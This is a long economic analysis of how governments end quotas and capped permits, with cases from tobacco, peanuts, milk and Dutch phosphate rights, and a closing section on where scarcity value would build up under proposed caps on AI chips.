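How well peanut quota owners did depends on what their quota earned, and estimates of that differ widely. One comparison put the payment at 24 years of average lease income, which implies a rent of about 2.3 cents a pound. At a 5% return, the payments were worth slightly more than the same rent paid forever, which is generous for a quota threatened by imports. Another comparison valued the quota by the gap between the supported price and a world price, and put the payment at only four years of that value. Lease income is the better guide to what owners lost, since some of the price gap would have gone toward the cost of growing the peanuts.

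In Ontario's 2009 buyout, the Canadian government paid tobacco growers to leave the industry, and 99.5% of quota holders accepted, for an average of about US$242,000 each. But the government then let anyone with a buyer's contract apply for a licence to grow tobacco. According to Schmitz and colleagues, people who had never farmed took out licences, and growers who had accepted the money went on producing under those licences. Production more than doubled in 2010. The US buyout avoided this problem because Congress was not paying anyone to stop growing tobacco.

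### The arithmetic of a buyout

In the taxi example, each year repeal moves $50,000 per licence from owners to passengers, who also gain $5,000 per licence from extra rides. If the city has 1,000 licences, passengers could compensate owners for the $50 million they lose each year and still be $5 million better off.

The $50 million is hard to raise without losing the gain. A charge on taxi rides would push fares back up to their old level, and the extra rides would disappear. Schmitz and colleagues make this point about farm quotas, where a tax on the product equal to the rent takes the quota's place and leaves nobody better or worse off while it lasts. A general tax would keep fares low but discourage work and trade elsewhere in the economy. If each dollar raised does 10 cents of damage, the total damage is $5 million, which cancels the gain.

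The break-even tax cost per dollar is therefore the value of the extra trade divided by the rent. Under the triangle method applied to New York's medallions, this ratio is half the percentage by which trade grows when the cap ends. A buyout that increases taxi rides by 20% breaks even at a tax cost of 10 cents per dollar, and one that increases them by 50% breaks even at 25 cents.

A charge on users can still work if it is temporary, like the milk levy that paid for Australia's dairy reform. In the taxi example, a licence is worth $333,000 at a 10% repeal risk, and a charge that raises $50,000 a year for each licence would pay that off in a little over eight years. Passengers would pay the old fares until then and lower fares afterwards. But if owners fully trust the cap, the licence costs $1 million, and $50,000 a year covers only the interest, so the charge would never end. A buyout funded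 by users is therefore very hard when owners trust the cap. The $333,000 price is less of a bargain than it looks, though, because it reflects a real chance that passengers would have got rid of the cap for nothing.

The peanut buyout passes this test, though not easily. Schmitz and colleagues estimate that it cost the government $264 million a year, and that consumers and producers together gained $25 million to $41 million more than that. The buyout therefore breaks even in a given year if raising each dollar of tax costs the economy 9 to 16 cents. American budget officials had long told agencies to assume 25 cents, and at that rate the buyout produced a net loss during the five years of payments, but the gains continued afterward. The total tax cost comes to about $286 million in present value, which gains of that size would recover in 9 to 17 years. The buyout was worthwhile if the quotas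 would otherwise have survived that long, which growing imports made uncertain.

For tobacco, they estimate a net gain to the United States of about $40 million a year, or only 7 cents for each dollar of rent. The gain is the same whether Congress paid owners nothing, the true value of their quota or too much, because in their model the payment only moves money from cigarette companies to farmers. That assumption is strong but reasonable here. The charge came to about 5 cents a pack. If companies absorbed it, it changed little, and if they passed it on, it slightly discouraged smoking, which most governments want to do anyway. The leaf in a pack had cost only about 2.5 cents, so cheaper tobacco gave people little reason to smoke more.

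In another version of the model, the buyout makes the world $91 million a year worse off, because foreign buyers lose $130 million. This version treats the charge as a tax on leaf and assumes importers passed their share on to foreigners. But those importers were selling to Americans, and American leaf became cheaper for foreign buyers. Average yearly exports of flue-cured tobacco rose from 209 million pounds before the buyout to 270 million after it.

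Foreign buyers made it harder to fund the buyout from the gains of ending the quota. At 2005 volumes, the fall in leaf prices saved buyers about $340 million a year, but more than half of that went to buyers abroad, who paid nothing towards the buyout. American manufacturers saved about $150 million a year on leaf and paid around $1 billion a year in charges. When a country exports much of a capped good, it cannot tax many of the people who gain from ending the cap. The quota had also made foreigners pay more for American leaf, and some economists had argued that this could make the quota profitable for the country as a whole.

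All of these estimates depend on how strongly growers and buyers respond to price. Choices' *Nicotine Standard for Combusted Cigarettes Could Have Major Economic Impacts* warns that most measurements of these responses for tobacco predate the buyout and vary widely. Schmitz and his colleagues assume that growers respond nearly three times as strongly in one version of their model as in the other. The conclusion that the gain was small compared with the money that changed hands is therefore safer than the $40 million figure.

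### Kaplow's objection

So far the calculation assumes that the cap already exists and nobody expected the buyout. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, argues that this is the wrong way to judge compensation, because people who expect it will behave differently beforehand. If a government always pays for flood damage, people will build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profit in dry years and pass on the loss in wet ones. He thinks the same holds for losses caused by changes in the law.

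At a 10% yearly risk of repeal, a promise of full compensation would raise the price of the taxi licence from $333,000 to $1 million. The promise triples the gain to whoever receives the first licences, and so triples the amount worth spending to get the cap passed. Kaplow makes this point about special interests in general. Compensation makes a bad policy easier to end, but expecting it gives people more reason to lobby for the policy in the first place.

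He is equally sceptical of the argument that late buyers relied on the law. Whether they could reasonably expect compensation depends on whether the government usually gives it, so their expectations cannot be used to decide whether it should. He also does not accept that owners need the government to protect them from risk, because shareholders can spread their money across many companies and others can buy insurance. This argument is less convincing for a farmer with most of his wealth in quota, since nobody sells insurance against the repeal of a farm programme. It is quite convincing for the typical tobacco landlord, who stood to lose $1,300 a year.

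One answer to Kaplow is that his argument matters less for permits than for buildings. Building a house on a flood plain uses up bricks and labour, but overpaying for a taxi licence only transfers money to the seller. With permits, the waste comes from lobbying and from the barns and equipment people buy to use them.

A farmer who lobbied for quotas in 1938 would have valued a dollar of compensation in 2004 at about 4 cents, even if he had foreseen it, so the buyout can hardly have encouraged the original programme. But it may encourage later ones, and owners of other quotas can reasonably demand more after seeing what tobacco owners received. Kaplow points out that a government can't prevent this by promising never to pay and then making an exception each time, because people will learn to ignore the promise.

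The strongest argument for compensation is that a harmful cap may never end without it. Kaplow takes this seriously. If a reform's supporters can pay all of its losers and still want it, the reform is probably a good one. But he worries that governments pay only the losers with political influence, and do so for bad reforms as well as good ones. The tobacco buyout gives this worry some support, since the owners and growers had members of Congress to insist on their payment, while the smokers who probably paid much of the bill had no say in the terms.

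If a government is going to ease the losses from a reform anyway, Kaplow prefers payment to delay. Compensation goes only to those who invested before the change, and the reform can take full effect at once. Delay prolongs the harm and lets newcomers take advantage of the old rules.

### Public opinion

Buyouts are rare, possibly in part because voters dislike paying people to give up a privilege. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021), in *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups*, tested this with survey experiments in the United States. They asked about paying tax-preparation companies to accept a simpler tax system, paying the coal industry to accept the closure of coal power plants, and offering amnesty to dictators to end civil wars. They varied the descriptions between respondents to see which details affected their opinions.

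All three buyouts had majority support, which was clear for coal in every version of the question but slim for the other two. Respondents were more willing to pay workers than to pay the companies that employed them. Support for the coal buyout fell when respondents were reminded that a buyout might encourage other groups to hold out for money, a concern close to Kaplow's objection. The reminder made no difference to support for the other two.

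Respondents seemed to think of a buyout more as a way to redistribute money than as a way to make the country richer. Support was highest among Democrats and lowest among Republicans, with independents in between. People who had received no government cheque during the Covid-19 pandemic became less supportive when the researchers reminded them of this.

The respondents had nothing at stake, and nobody was campaigning against the proposals. Their answers are still evidence against the idea that voters will always reject a visible payment, and they suggest that how the payment is described matters a great deal. Supporters of the tobacco buyout could describe it as help for farmers, although most recipients did not farm tobacco.

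## Raising the cap until permits are worth little: milk quotas

A government can also end a cap by raising it in announced steps until it no longer binds. The European Union ended its milk quotas this way. It decided in 2003 to end them in 2015, raised them slightly almost every year from 2008, and let them expire on 31 March 2015. By then quota was worth almost nothing in most member countries, but it was still expensive in those where farmers wanted to produce more.

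### A five-year measure that lasted 31 years

In the early 1980s the EU (then the European Community) bought butter and skimmed milk powder whenever their prices fell to a guaranteed level. Farmers produced far more than people wanted to eat, and public stores filled with over a million tonnes of surplus. Cutting the guaranteed price would have hurt farmers directly, so in 1984 governments capped output instead. Each country received a quota and divided it among its farmers. If a country exceeded its quota, the farmers who had produced too much paid a fine called the superlevy. In the last years of quotas, the fine was about 28 cents a kilogram, nearly as much as the milk sold for.

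Governments adopted the quotas for five years and then extended them several times, according to Agriland's *10 things you need to know about milk quota abolition*. The extensions suited farmers who had paid for quota and farmers in high-cost regions, who feared that production would move elsewhere. Ireland, whose dairy industry was still growing, had opposed quotas from the start (Donnellan, Hennessy and Thorne, *The End of the Quota Era*). In the negotiations over a 1999 reform, Britain, Denmark, Italy and Sweden pressed for an end date, but the other governments prevailed and extended the quotas to 2008. In 2003 ministers agreed to one more extension, to 2015. In *EU milk quota abolition the 'closing of a chapter in the history'*, Astley (2015) dates the dismantling of the system from that decision.

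Ministers confirmed the end date in 2008, although German farmers complained that there was already too much milk. Italy was allowed to take its whole 5% quota increase at once, according to Dairy Herd's *EU to Eliminate Milk Quotas in 2015*. By 2015 the German and Irish governments welcomed the end of quotas, while farmers who feared an oversupply of milk held a mock funeral outside the European Parliament, according to DW's *EU ditches milk quotas* (2015).

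The original reason for the quotas had mostly gone by then. Reforms had lowered guaranteed prices and instead paid farmers directly, mostly regardless of output, so farmers no longer had much reason to produce for the public stores. The European Court of Auditors (2009) found that quotas had limited production without ending overproduction, and that the price farmers received had fallen in real terms.

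In 2009, the recession cut demand and the EU had to buy 76,000 tonnes of butter and 257,000 tonnes of milk powder. Farmers were delivering much less milk than their quotas allowed, so the cap could not have prevented the surplus. The European Commission's *Evolution of the market situation* (2010) credits the purchases with restoring balance by removing the equivalent of 1% or 2% of production from the market.

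### Raising the quotas in steps

Governments raised the quotas by 2% in April 2008 and by 1% in each of the next five years. A change in how they adjusted for the fat content of milk added roughly another 1%, so the cap rose by about 8% in total. The law's table, *National quotas and restructuring reserve quantities referred to in Article 66* (2009), lists every step in advance. Belgium's quota, for example, was to rise from 3.43 million tonnes in 2008/09 to 3.60 million in 2013/14 and stay there for the final year.

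The European Commission (2009) described the aim as a "soft landing", in which the value of quota would gradually fall to zero by 1 April 2015. Besides raising the cap, the EU could reduce that value by lowering the milk price, which also shrinks the scarcity rent. The 2003 reform cut the support price of butter by 25% and of skimmed milk powder by 15% over a few years. In return, farmers received a payment that rose to 3.55 cents per kilogram of quota. Owners therefore received money while their quota was losing value, although the EU described it as compensation for lower prices.

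Quotas would expire unless governments passed a new law, and they could pass one only if the Commission proposed it. The Commission had been willing to propose an extension in every earlier round, but this time it refused to reopen the question even for governments that wanted quotas to rise faster. Ireland's agriculture minister complained in a parliamentary answer that the Commission had resisted his attempts to ease the transition (Oireachtas, 2013). A government that wants an end date to hold can copy this arrangement by making expiry the default and giving the power to propose an extension to a body that does not depend on permit holders for votes.

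The quota increases hardly mattered in most of Europe, because farmers were no longer filling their quotas. In 2009/10 deliveries were 12% below quota in Britain, 10% below in Ireland, 9% below in France and 38% below in Romania. Only Denmark, the Netherlands and Cyprus exceeded their quotas, and they owed about €19 million in fines. Just Food's *EU fines for exceeding milk quotas drop in 2009/10* reports that these fines, known as the superlevy, had totalled €340 million in 2007/08 and €99 million a year later.

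But farmers could buy quota only within their own country, so a Dutch farmer who was short of it could not use the large unused quota in Britain or France. In 2011/12 EU deliveries were 4.7% below the total quota while six countries exceeded their national quotas, according to The Cattle Site's *Evolution of the Market Situation* (2013), a reprint of the Commission's second progress report. If farmers could have traded quota across borders, it would probably have lost its value several years earlier, since the EU as a whole had more than it needed. Governments were unlikely to allow this. In a debate recorded in the European Parliament's *European milk producers* (2012), the commissioner listed where milk would be produced after quotas ended among members' main worries.

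### What German farmers paid

German farmers traded quota at public auctions held several times a year, which left a good record of prices. In January 2001 a kilogram of quota cost 88 cents in Bavaria, according to Dick, an official at the Bavarian quota exchange. Quotas were then due to expire in 2008. A buyer who believed that date and wanted a 5% return would have needed a rent of about 13 cents a year, more than a third of the milk price. Buyers more likely expected another extension, since a rent of just over 4 cents a year would justify that price if it lasted forever.

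The table gives later prices for western Germany. The last column shows the yearly rent that would justify each price if quota became worthless in 2015, with rent after the current year discounted at 5% a year.

| Auction | Price (cents per kg) | Quota years left | Implied rent (cents per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | 20 | 6 | 3.8 |
| November 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| November 2013 | 7 | 2 | 3.6 |
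| November 2014 | 14 | 1 | 14.0 |

The prices come from the German farming paper LW (2009), from results published by Bavaria's agricultural research centre, LfL (2012, 2014), and from *Drohende Superabgabe treibt Milchquotenpreise in die Höhe* (2013), a report on the November 2013 auction.

The quota price fell by 75% between 2009 and 2012, as the Commission had intended. It then nearly tripled in two years, although the quota was about to expire. Milk prices had recovered, German farmers were producing more than the national quota, and they expected to pay the superlevy. The price in eastern Germany at the last auction was only 5 cents, according to *Milchquotenbörse verabschiedet sich mit Rekordhandelsmenge* (2014).

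A falling permit price is therefore weak evidence that a phase-out is working. In 2009 a buyer paid 20 cents for six years of quota, and in 2014 he paid 14 cents for the last five months. The cap was restricting him far more in 2014, even though the permit was cheaper. Dividing the price by the years left, as the table does, gives a better warning. The Commission's report at the end of 2012 did not foresee the problem. It projected that the EU would deliver about 6% less milk than allowed in the last quota year, and concluded that no change was necessary.

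### Buying a permit that is about to expire

Kay considered phasing out taxi licences but rejected the idea, asking "who would want to buy an asset certain to depreciate?" He expected licence holders to lose heavily and supply to barely increase.

At the last quota auction in western Germany, 4,760 farmers tried to buy quota that would be worthless in five months, and 3,464 succeeded. Each kilogram of quota cost 14 cents and could save a farmer up to 28 cents in superlevy, the fine on milk produced above quota. It was therefore worth buying if he otherwise expected to be fined more than 14 cents per kilogram on his extra milk. A phase-out lowers the price of a permit until it is worth buying for the use that remains, just as people buy cars and milking machines that they know will lose value.

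Kay was right that holders lose. If owners of the $1 million taxi licence learn that it will expire in seven years, the notice that EU farmers had from 2008, its price immediately falls to about $304,000, counting the first year's rent at once as in the table. Twelve years' notice reduces the loss, but the price still falls to about $465,000. The Bavarian farmer who paid 88 cents in 2001 needed to earn more than 8 cents a year until 2015 to recover his money with 5% interest. Judging by later prices, he earned much less in most of those years.

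His prediction about supply is harder to judge. The Cattle Site's *Countries Face Huge Fines For Exceeding Quota* reports that EU deliveries fell by 0.6% in 2009/10 and rose in only ten countries, even though the EU had raised its quotas. This seems consistent with the small increase he expected, but the cause was weak demand for milk, and most farmers had no need for more quota.

The Netherlands is a better test, because farmers there used all their quota. *Quick scan gevolgen van afschaffing melkquotum* (2015), a briefing by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, finds that farmers began expanding in 2007 because they expected quotas to end. By 2014 they had 11% more cows and produced 16% more milk. Agricultural economists had predicted that abolition would increase production by 20%, so most of the growth came before the cap was lifted. A farmer who expects a cap to end has good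 reason to buy only the permits he needs this year and spend the rest of his money on barns and cows, which he will still have afterwards.

Kay's objection also depends on newcomers having to buy the extra permits, but EU governments gave farmers additional quota free. Buyers at Bavaria's July 2014 auction received some from a state reserve on top of what they bought, which cut the effective price from 10 cents to 8.6, according to LfL's *Milchquotenpreis steigt noch einmal auf nun 10 Cent* (2014). If a government gives away permits that are about to expire, supply can grow even when nobody wants to invest in permits.

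A gradual phase-out delays the gains for farmers who want to expand. A Dutch study by van Berkum, de Bont and colleagues (2006), *Europees zuivelbeleid in de komende jaren*, found that these farmers would benefit from ending quotas at once. In simulations described in The Cattle Site's *The Future Of European Dairy Policy*, a larger increase in quota before 2015 cost small, extensive Dutch farms about €2,000 each and earned large, intensive ones about €5,000. The gradual phase-out protected farmers who had no plans to expand, partly at the expense of those who did.

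### The slump of 2015 and 2016

European farmers received about 40 cents a kilogram for milk at the start of 2014 and about 26 cents by the summer of 2016. The fall began in 2014, while quotas were still in force, although many farmers blamed the end of quotas. American milk output in September 2014 was 4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Milk Market Observatory (2014), the EU's dairy statistics service, and Australian output was growing at a similar rate. In August 2014 Russia, which had been a large buyer of European cheese, banned its import, and Chinese companies that had stocked up on milk powder cut their purchases.

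Quotas had not prevented an equally bad slump in 2009. The average price that May was about 25 cents, slightly below the 2016 low, which is evidence against the view that quotas would have protected farmers in 2016.

Still, the end of quotas probably made the second slump worse. EU output grew by 2% to 3% in 2015, and especially fast in Ireland and the Netherlands. The Commission had found that removing 1% or 2% of production was enough to steady the market in 2009, so an increase of that size could do real damage in a falling market. It is unclear how much of the growth was due to the end of quotas. Farmers had expanded before 2015 partly because they knew the cap was ending and partly because prices were high, and the growth in their herds doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

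The Commission bought and stored surplus products and handed out emergency subsidies. When this failed to raise prices, it offered farmers 14 cents for each litre they did not deliver over three months, according to the *Analysis of the EU volume reduction programme 2016/17* by the European Milk Board, a farmers' group that wants limits on output during crises. The Commission had suggested a similar voluntary scheme in 2010, in case the market collapsed. The payments cut output without creating a permit that anyone could sell, so later farmers had nothing to buy or defend.

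Prices recovered in 2017. The average income of an Irish dairy farm rose from a little over €50,000 in 2016 to about €86,000 in 2017. Irish farmers produced about 40% more milk in 2019 than in 2014. Belgian farmers and others with higher costs had less to gain from being allowed to produce more, and the low prices before the recovery hurt them just as much. Average incomes don't show how many farms closed during the slump, so they make the years after 2015 look better than they were for the farmers who left.

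### Australia ends its controls in one day

Australia removed its milk controls on 1 July 2000 without raising any quota first. State governments had kept the price of drinking milk high, and New South Wales, Queensland and Western Australia used quotas to decide which farmers could sell at that price. In the final year of the controls, farmers received 45.5 Australian cents a litre for drinking milk and 22.1 cents for milk that went into butter and cheese, according to Harris (2007). Many farmers in New South Wales held quota worth several hundred thousand dollars.

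In 1991 a government commission recommended that the states phase out the price controls and quotas by July 1999, but the states and the industry ignored it, according to *The story of deregulation in the dairy industry* (Edwards, 2003). In April 1992 the federal government announced that its own support for butter and cheese milk would end in June 2000. That support also affected drinking milk, because it sent money to Victoria, the largest producer, and gave Victorian producers a reason not to sell cheap milk in Sydney. Without it, Victorian milk would flow into New South Wales and destroy the value of the quotas there.

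Quota holders in New South Wales thus had eight years' warning, though no law set an end date for their quotas. The state government's review still recommended keeping the quotas, and most of the support came from members tied to the industry. The system ended because Victoria decided in 1999 to deregulate, and the other states could not keep Victorian milk out.

The federal government offered farmers about A$1.7 billion over eight years, provided every state agreed to deregulate. Farmers received 46.23 cents for each litre of drinking milk they had delivered in 1998–99 and an average of 8.96 cents for each litre of other milk. An average farm received A$143,000 in New South Wales and A$72,000 in Victoria.

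These sums were small compared with what some owners lost. The drinking-milk payment equaled about two years of the price difference between the two kinds of milk, while a permanent quota would have been worth about twenty years of it. Farmers accepted the payment because by 1999 the alternative was deregulation with no payment. Victorian farmers, who had the most to gain from selling milk in other states, backed the change with 89% of votes cast.

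Consumers paid for the package through a levy of 11 cents a litre on retail milk, much as smokers probably paid for the tobacco buyout. The levy was about half the old price difference, so milk could still become cheaper at once. Supermarket prices fell by an average of 22 cents a litre in the first six months, levy included. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the immediate fall at 12 cents. Edwards estimates that the levy cost each consumer about A$100 over eight years.

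He doubts that the payments were justified. Nearly half the money went to milk used in butter and cheese, and the end of support for that milk had been scheduled eight years earlier. The government called the package help with adjustment, but it paid farmers according to their past output and let them spend the money as they liked, so it was in effect compensation. He also notes that the government took advice from the dairy industry's own council and never asked the commission that normally advised it on such reforms.

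The sudden change cut farm milk prices sharply where quotas had been valuable. Prices fell by 29% in New South Wales and 30% in Western Australia, according to government economists' figures quoted in *Dairy devastation*, an article in the left-wing campaigning weekly Green Left. In 2001 the government added A$140 million in aid because prices had fallen further than many farmers expected, and extended the levy to pay for it.

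Quotas had not kept small farms in business either. The number of Australian dairy farms fell by 70% between 1971 and 2000, while the industry was heavily regulated. A phase-out from 1991 would have spread the loss over several years and might have made the payments unnecessary, but the state governments that had created the quotas would have had to agree to it. Europe could phase out its quotas gradually because they already had an end date and were nearly worthless in most countries.

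### A new cap in the Netherlands

After milk quotas ended, Dutch dairy farmers worked without a cap for less than three years. Cow manure contains phosphate, and too much of it pollutes rivers and groundwater. The Netherlands has a ceiling of 173 million kilograms of phosphate a year, tied to an exemption from EU manure rules, and 84.9 million of that is for dairy cattle. By limiting the number of cows, the quotas had also limited manure, though that was not their purpose. Milk production rose sharply once they ended, and the country exceeded its phosphate ceiling the same year.

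The government responded with a new permit, the phosphate right, which lets a farm produce one kilogram of phosphate a year from dairy cattle. But EU law treats free tradable permits as a subsidy, and the Commission would not allow such a subsidy while the country was over its ceiling (Goumans 2017). Farmers therefore had to reduce their herds first. The number of dairy cows fell by more than 190,000, or 11%, during 2017 and 2018, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Phosphate output from livestock manure down again* (2019), and nearly 600 of about 16,000 dairy farms announced they would close.

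Trading in phosphate rights began on 1 January 2018. Farms received their rights free, based mainly on the cattle they had held on 2 July 2015. The government then cut the allocation by 8.3%, but only for farms that produced more phosphate than their land could absorb.

In January 2018 the rights sold for €181 each, which made the first 79 million of them worth about €14.3 billion, according to de Snoo. That averages nearly €700,000 for each of the 20,670 recipients. A market study for the Dutch government by Meindert, van der Kooij and colleagues (2019), *Marktscan fosfaatrechten en verkenning noodzaak markttoezicht*, found asking prices of about €175 in early summer, €275 in the autumn and €190 to €200 at the end of the year. According to the study, these are only rough guides because no official body records what buyers pay.

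Suppose a farm's cattle needed 4,000 rights. After the cut it received 3,668 free, worth about €734,000 at €200 each. Its owner could collect that money only by giving up farming, but he immediately had to buy the other 332 rights for about €66,000 or sell cows. Most buyers in early 2018 were replacing the 8.3% they had lost, according to *Phosphate rights price continues to increase* (van den Pol, 2018). Many already had the cows and the barn space, according to van Zessen's *Fosfaatrechtenmarkt komt tot rust*, and some had difficulty financing the purchase. New farmers had no free allocation and had to buy every right they needed.

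The farmers hit hardest were those who had expected no new limits after milk quotas ended. A farmer who borrowed to build a barn before 2015 and filled it after July of that year received no rights for the extra cows. A phase-out is supposed to encourage this kind of investment, but under the new cap he needed to buy permits for those cows from neighbours who had never expanded.

Some beef farmers received free rights for young cattle that the system was never meant to cover, so the government withdrew 319,000 rights from 2,676 farms. If a farmer had already sold these rights, the buyer kept them and the government recovered the gain from the seller. It could do this because it acted within months, while those who had gained were still easy to find.

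The Dutch system withholds 10% of the rights in most sales and leases, though not in those within a family. This rule removed about 420,000 rights from the market in 2018. It was meant to bring the total below the ceiling and discourage speculation, but it also makes the price of rights harder to interpret. A one-year lease cost about €30 at the end of 2018, or 15% of the purchase price, which would normally imply a repeal risk of about 10% a year. However, an owner who leases out 100 rights gets only 90 back, so most of the rent just makes up for the ten lost rights.

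The withheld rights go to a "phosphate bank", which is meant to lend them for five years to young farmers and to farms with enough land for their manure. Borrowers cannot sell them. The government planned to open the bank in November 2018 but postponed the opening until the total was below the ceiling. A permit that expires and cannot be transferred has no market price, so a young farmer who receives one pays nothing for its scarcity value, though he may still campaign to have it renewed.

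## Where scarcity value would build up under a cap on AI chips

Dutch phosphate rights had a market price as soon as farmers could trade them. There is no comparable evidence of scarcity value for AI chips, because no government appears to cap their production. Several groups of researchers have proposed caps, and their plans differ in who would receive the scarcity value.

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a new model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. A training-capable chip can do both, while an inference-only chip is impractical for training.

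### Limits on who may buy

The limits governments have imposed so far apply to buyers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into groups. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, an authorised company based in the middle group could buy up to 100,000 H100s or equivalent chips by the end of 2025, with the limit rising to 320,000 in 2027. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

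If the rule had lasted, authorisation would have been valuable in any country where businesses wanted more chips than they could get. Its holder could have bought chips at the ordinary price and rented them out at higher local rates. Elsewhere the rule would have made chips cheaper, because fewer buyers would have competed for them.

US limits on chip sales to China also give American customers a reason to oppose loosening them, although none of these customers holds a permit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that when supply is tight, making the older H200 chip for China uses memory, logic and packaging capacity that could produce newer chips for American buyers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites an estimate that current policy would let China buy just under a million H200s.

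A bill promoted by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez comes closer to a general cap. It would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that opposes the bill. Existing American data centres would become scarce, but developers could still rent computing power abroad, so the premium on American capacity could not rise much above the extra cost of doing that.

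### Quotas for chipmakers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the largest training runs. One control is a worldwide cap on the production of high-performance chips. Governments would agree on quotas and divide them among their own manufacturers. Inspectors would compare each factory's output with shipping records and a tamper-proof production log. A company that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence or lose access to the machines it needs.

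This plan would put most of the scarcity value in the production quotas. Owners of existing chips would receive a transitional gain when the cap began, but those chips would wear out. Within a few years, nearly every chip owner would have bought at the higher price, while manufacturers would still collect a premium on every new chip.

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer three precedents, which differ widely in how much lasting value they create. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use. A manufacturer whose allocation depends on next year's estimate cannot count on keeping it, so investors should pay less for that allocation. OPEC's members coordinate their oil output partly to raise their income, which makes a member's share of the total valuable enough to fight over. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 paid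 American farmers to plant less. The tobacco quotas that followed in 1938 lasted 66 years, and cigarette companies paid about $10 billion to end them.

Governments could change the chip quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. That flexibility is useful for safety, but raising a quota would lower the premium on both new and installed chips. Quota holders would have a reason to oppose every increase, and chip owners would often join them.

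Who captures the scarcity value also depends on which company receives the quota. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors they use, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. If Nvidia held the quota, it would still need TSMC to make the chips, so TSMC could raise its prices and take part of the premium. The memory makers would have less power to do this, since they would be competing to supply a limited number of chips. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, would sell fewer of them and would probably welcome repeal.

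A quota that counted chips would encourage manufacturers to put more computing power into each one. American tobacco farmers responded similarly to acreage limits, growing more leaf per acre until the government began to limit pounds instead. More powerful new chips would reduce what the old ones could earn, so the scarcity value would shift even further towards the manufacturers. Counting in H100-equivalents would close this loophole, as long as regulators could keep the measure up to date.

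### Stopping training-capable chips for ten years

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", according to Nautilus, which interviewed two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. Under the proposal, manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead of training-capable ones for about ten years. The researchers assume that the United States and China would both want the pause, provided each could verify that the other was complying.

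Governments would have to register and monitor existing training-capable chips. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers, explains that governments would phase out these chips once manufacturers were making enough inference-only ones. A few training-capable chips might remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

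At first, the scarcity value would be in the installed chips, because factories would have stopped making the kind most customers use, and Fithian says replacements would take time to produce. An owner whose chips already did only inference could charge more for them. An owner that had built a data centre for training would lose its main source of income, and the higher price of inference might not make up for it. The pause could therefore lower the price of that owner's chips.

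Inference-only chips could erode the scarcity value of installed chips, as ride-hailing did with taxi medallions. When an ordinary chip generates an answer, its arithmetic units run at single-digit percentages of their capacity, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). Generating answers takes a lot of memory and little calculation, so a chip designed around memory could do the same work with far less wasted hardware.

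Some designs go further and build one model's weights into the chip. The Canadian company Taalas claims it can start shipping such cards about two months after receiving a model's weights, according to AI Central, because only two of the chip's roughly 100 wiring layers have to change. Replacing millions of installed chips would take much longer than making those first deliveries. Customers have had little reason to buy a chip that runs only one model, because developers release better models so often. The three researchers expect such chips to become more attractive during a pause.

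Inference-only chips would have no lasting scarcity value under the cap if anyone could make them. But Holliday notes that manufacturers could build them to run only approved models. Each approval would then work as a valuable permit, because nobody outside the preserves could train a competing model. The researchers warn in Mint that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position.

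Suppose a developer earns an extra $1 billion a year because the pause prevents new rivals from appearing. Discounted at 10% a year, ten years of that income are worth about $6.1 billion when the pause begins. After five years, the remaining income is worth about $3.8 billion. The developer's model doesn't wear out, and the pause keeps it from becoming outdated, so its scarcity value lasts as long as buyers expect the pause to continue.

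The developer's share price would include that value. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Anyone who bought shares in such a company during a pause would pay a price that reflected the lack of new competitors, and would lose money if the pause ended sooner than expected.

### Monitored data centres

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits on training that would allow chip production to continue. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for those above 10^22. They estimate that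 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The countries in the agreement would locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had developed reliable monitoring devices to build into them.

Chips would have no scarcity value under this agreement, because factories could make as many as customers would buy. Their price might well fall, since developers could no longer use them to train larger models. So chip owners would have reason to oppose the agreement at the start, but most would have no reason to defend it later.

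Any scarcity value would build up in the approved data centres. Checking them requires inspectors, who may be in short supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, seven of which rely on on-site inspectors. Suppose a shortage of approved space let data centres charge an extra $1,000 a year for each chip they housed. At a 10% return, permanent approval to house one chip would be worth $10,000, and approval for 100,000 chips would be worth $1 billion.

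The approval would stay with the building when its owner replaced the chips, just as a taxi owner moves a medallion from an old cab to a new one. Governments could keep approvals from becoming scarce by hiring enough inspectors to approve every data centre that met the standard. An approval would then be worth only what it cost to obtain.

The notes to the draft treaty also discuss banning the production of new AI chips altogether if governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. Installed chips would then hold all the scarcity value, since nobody would have the right to make more.

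The notes recommend stricter rules for trade in chipmaking equipment than for trade in chips, because a chip typically lasts a few years while a factory can produce chips for many more. They warn that a country might build factories while in the treaty and then leave. The difference in lifespan also makes the right to manufacture worth much more than a chip.

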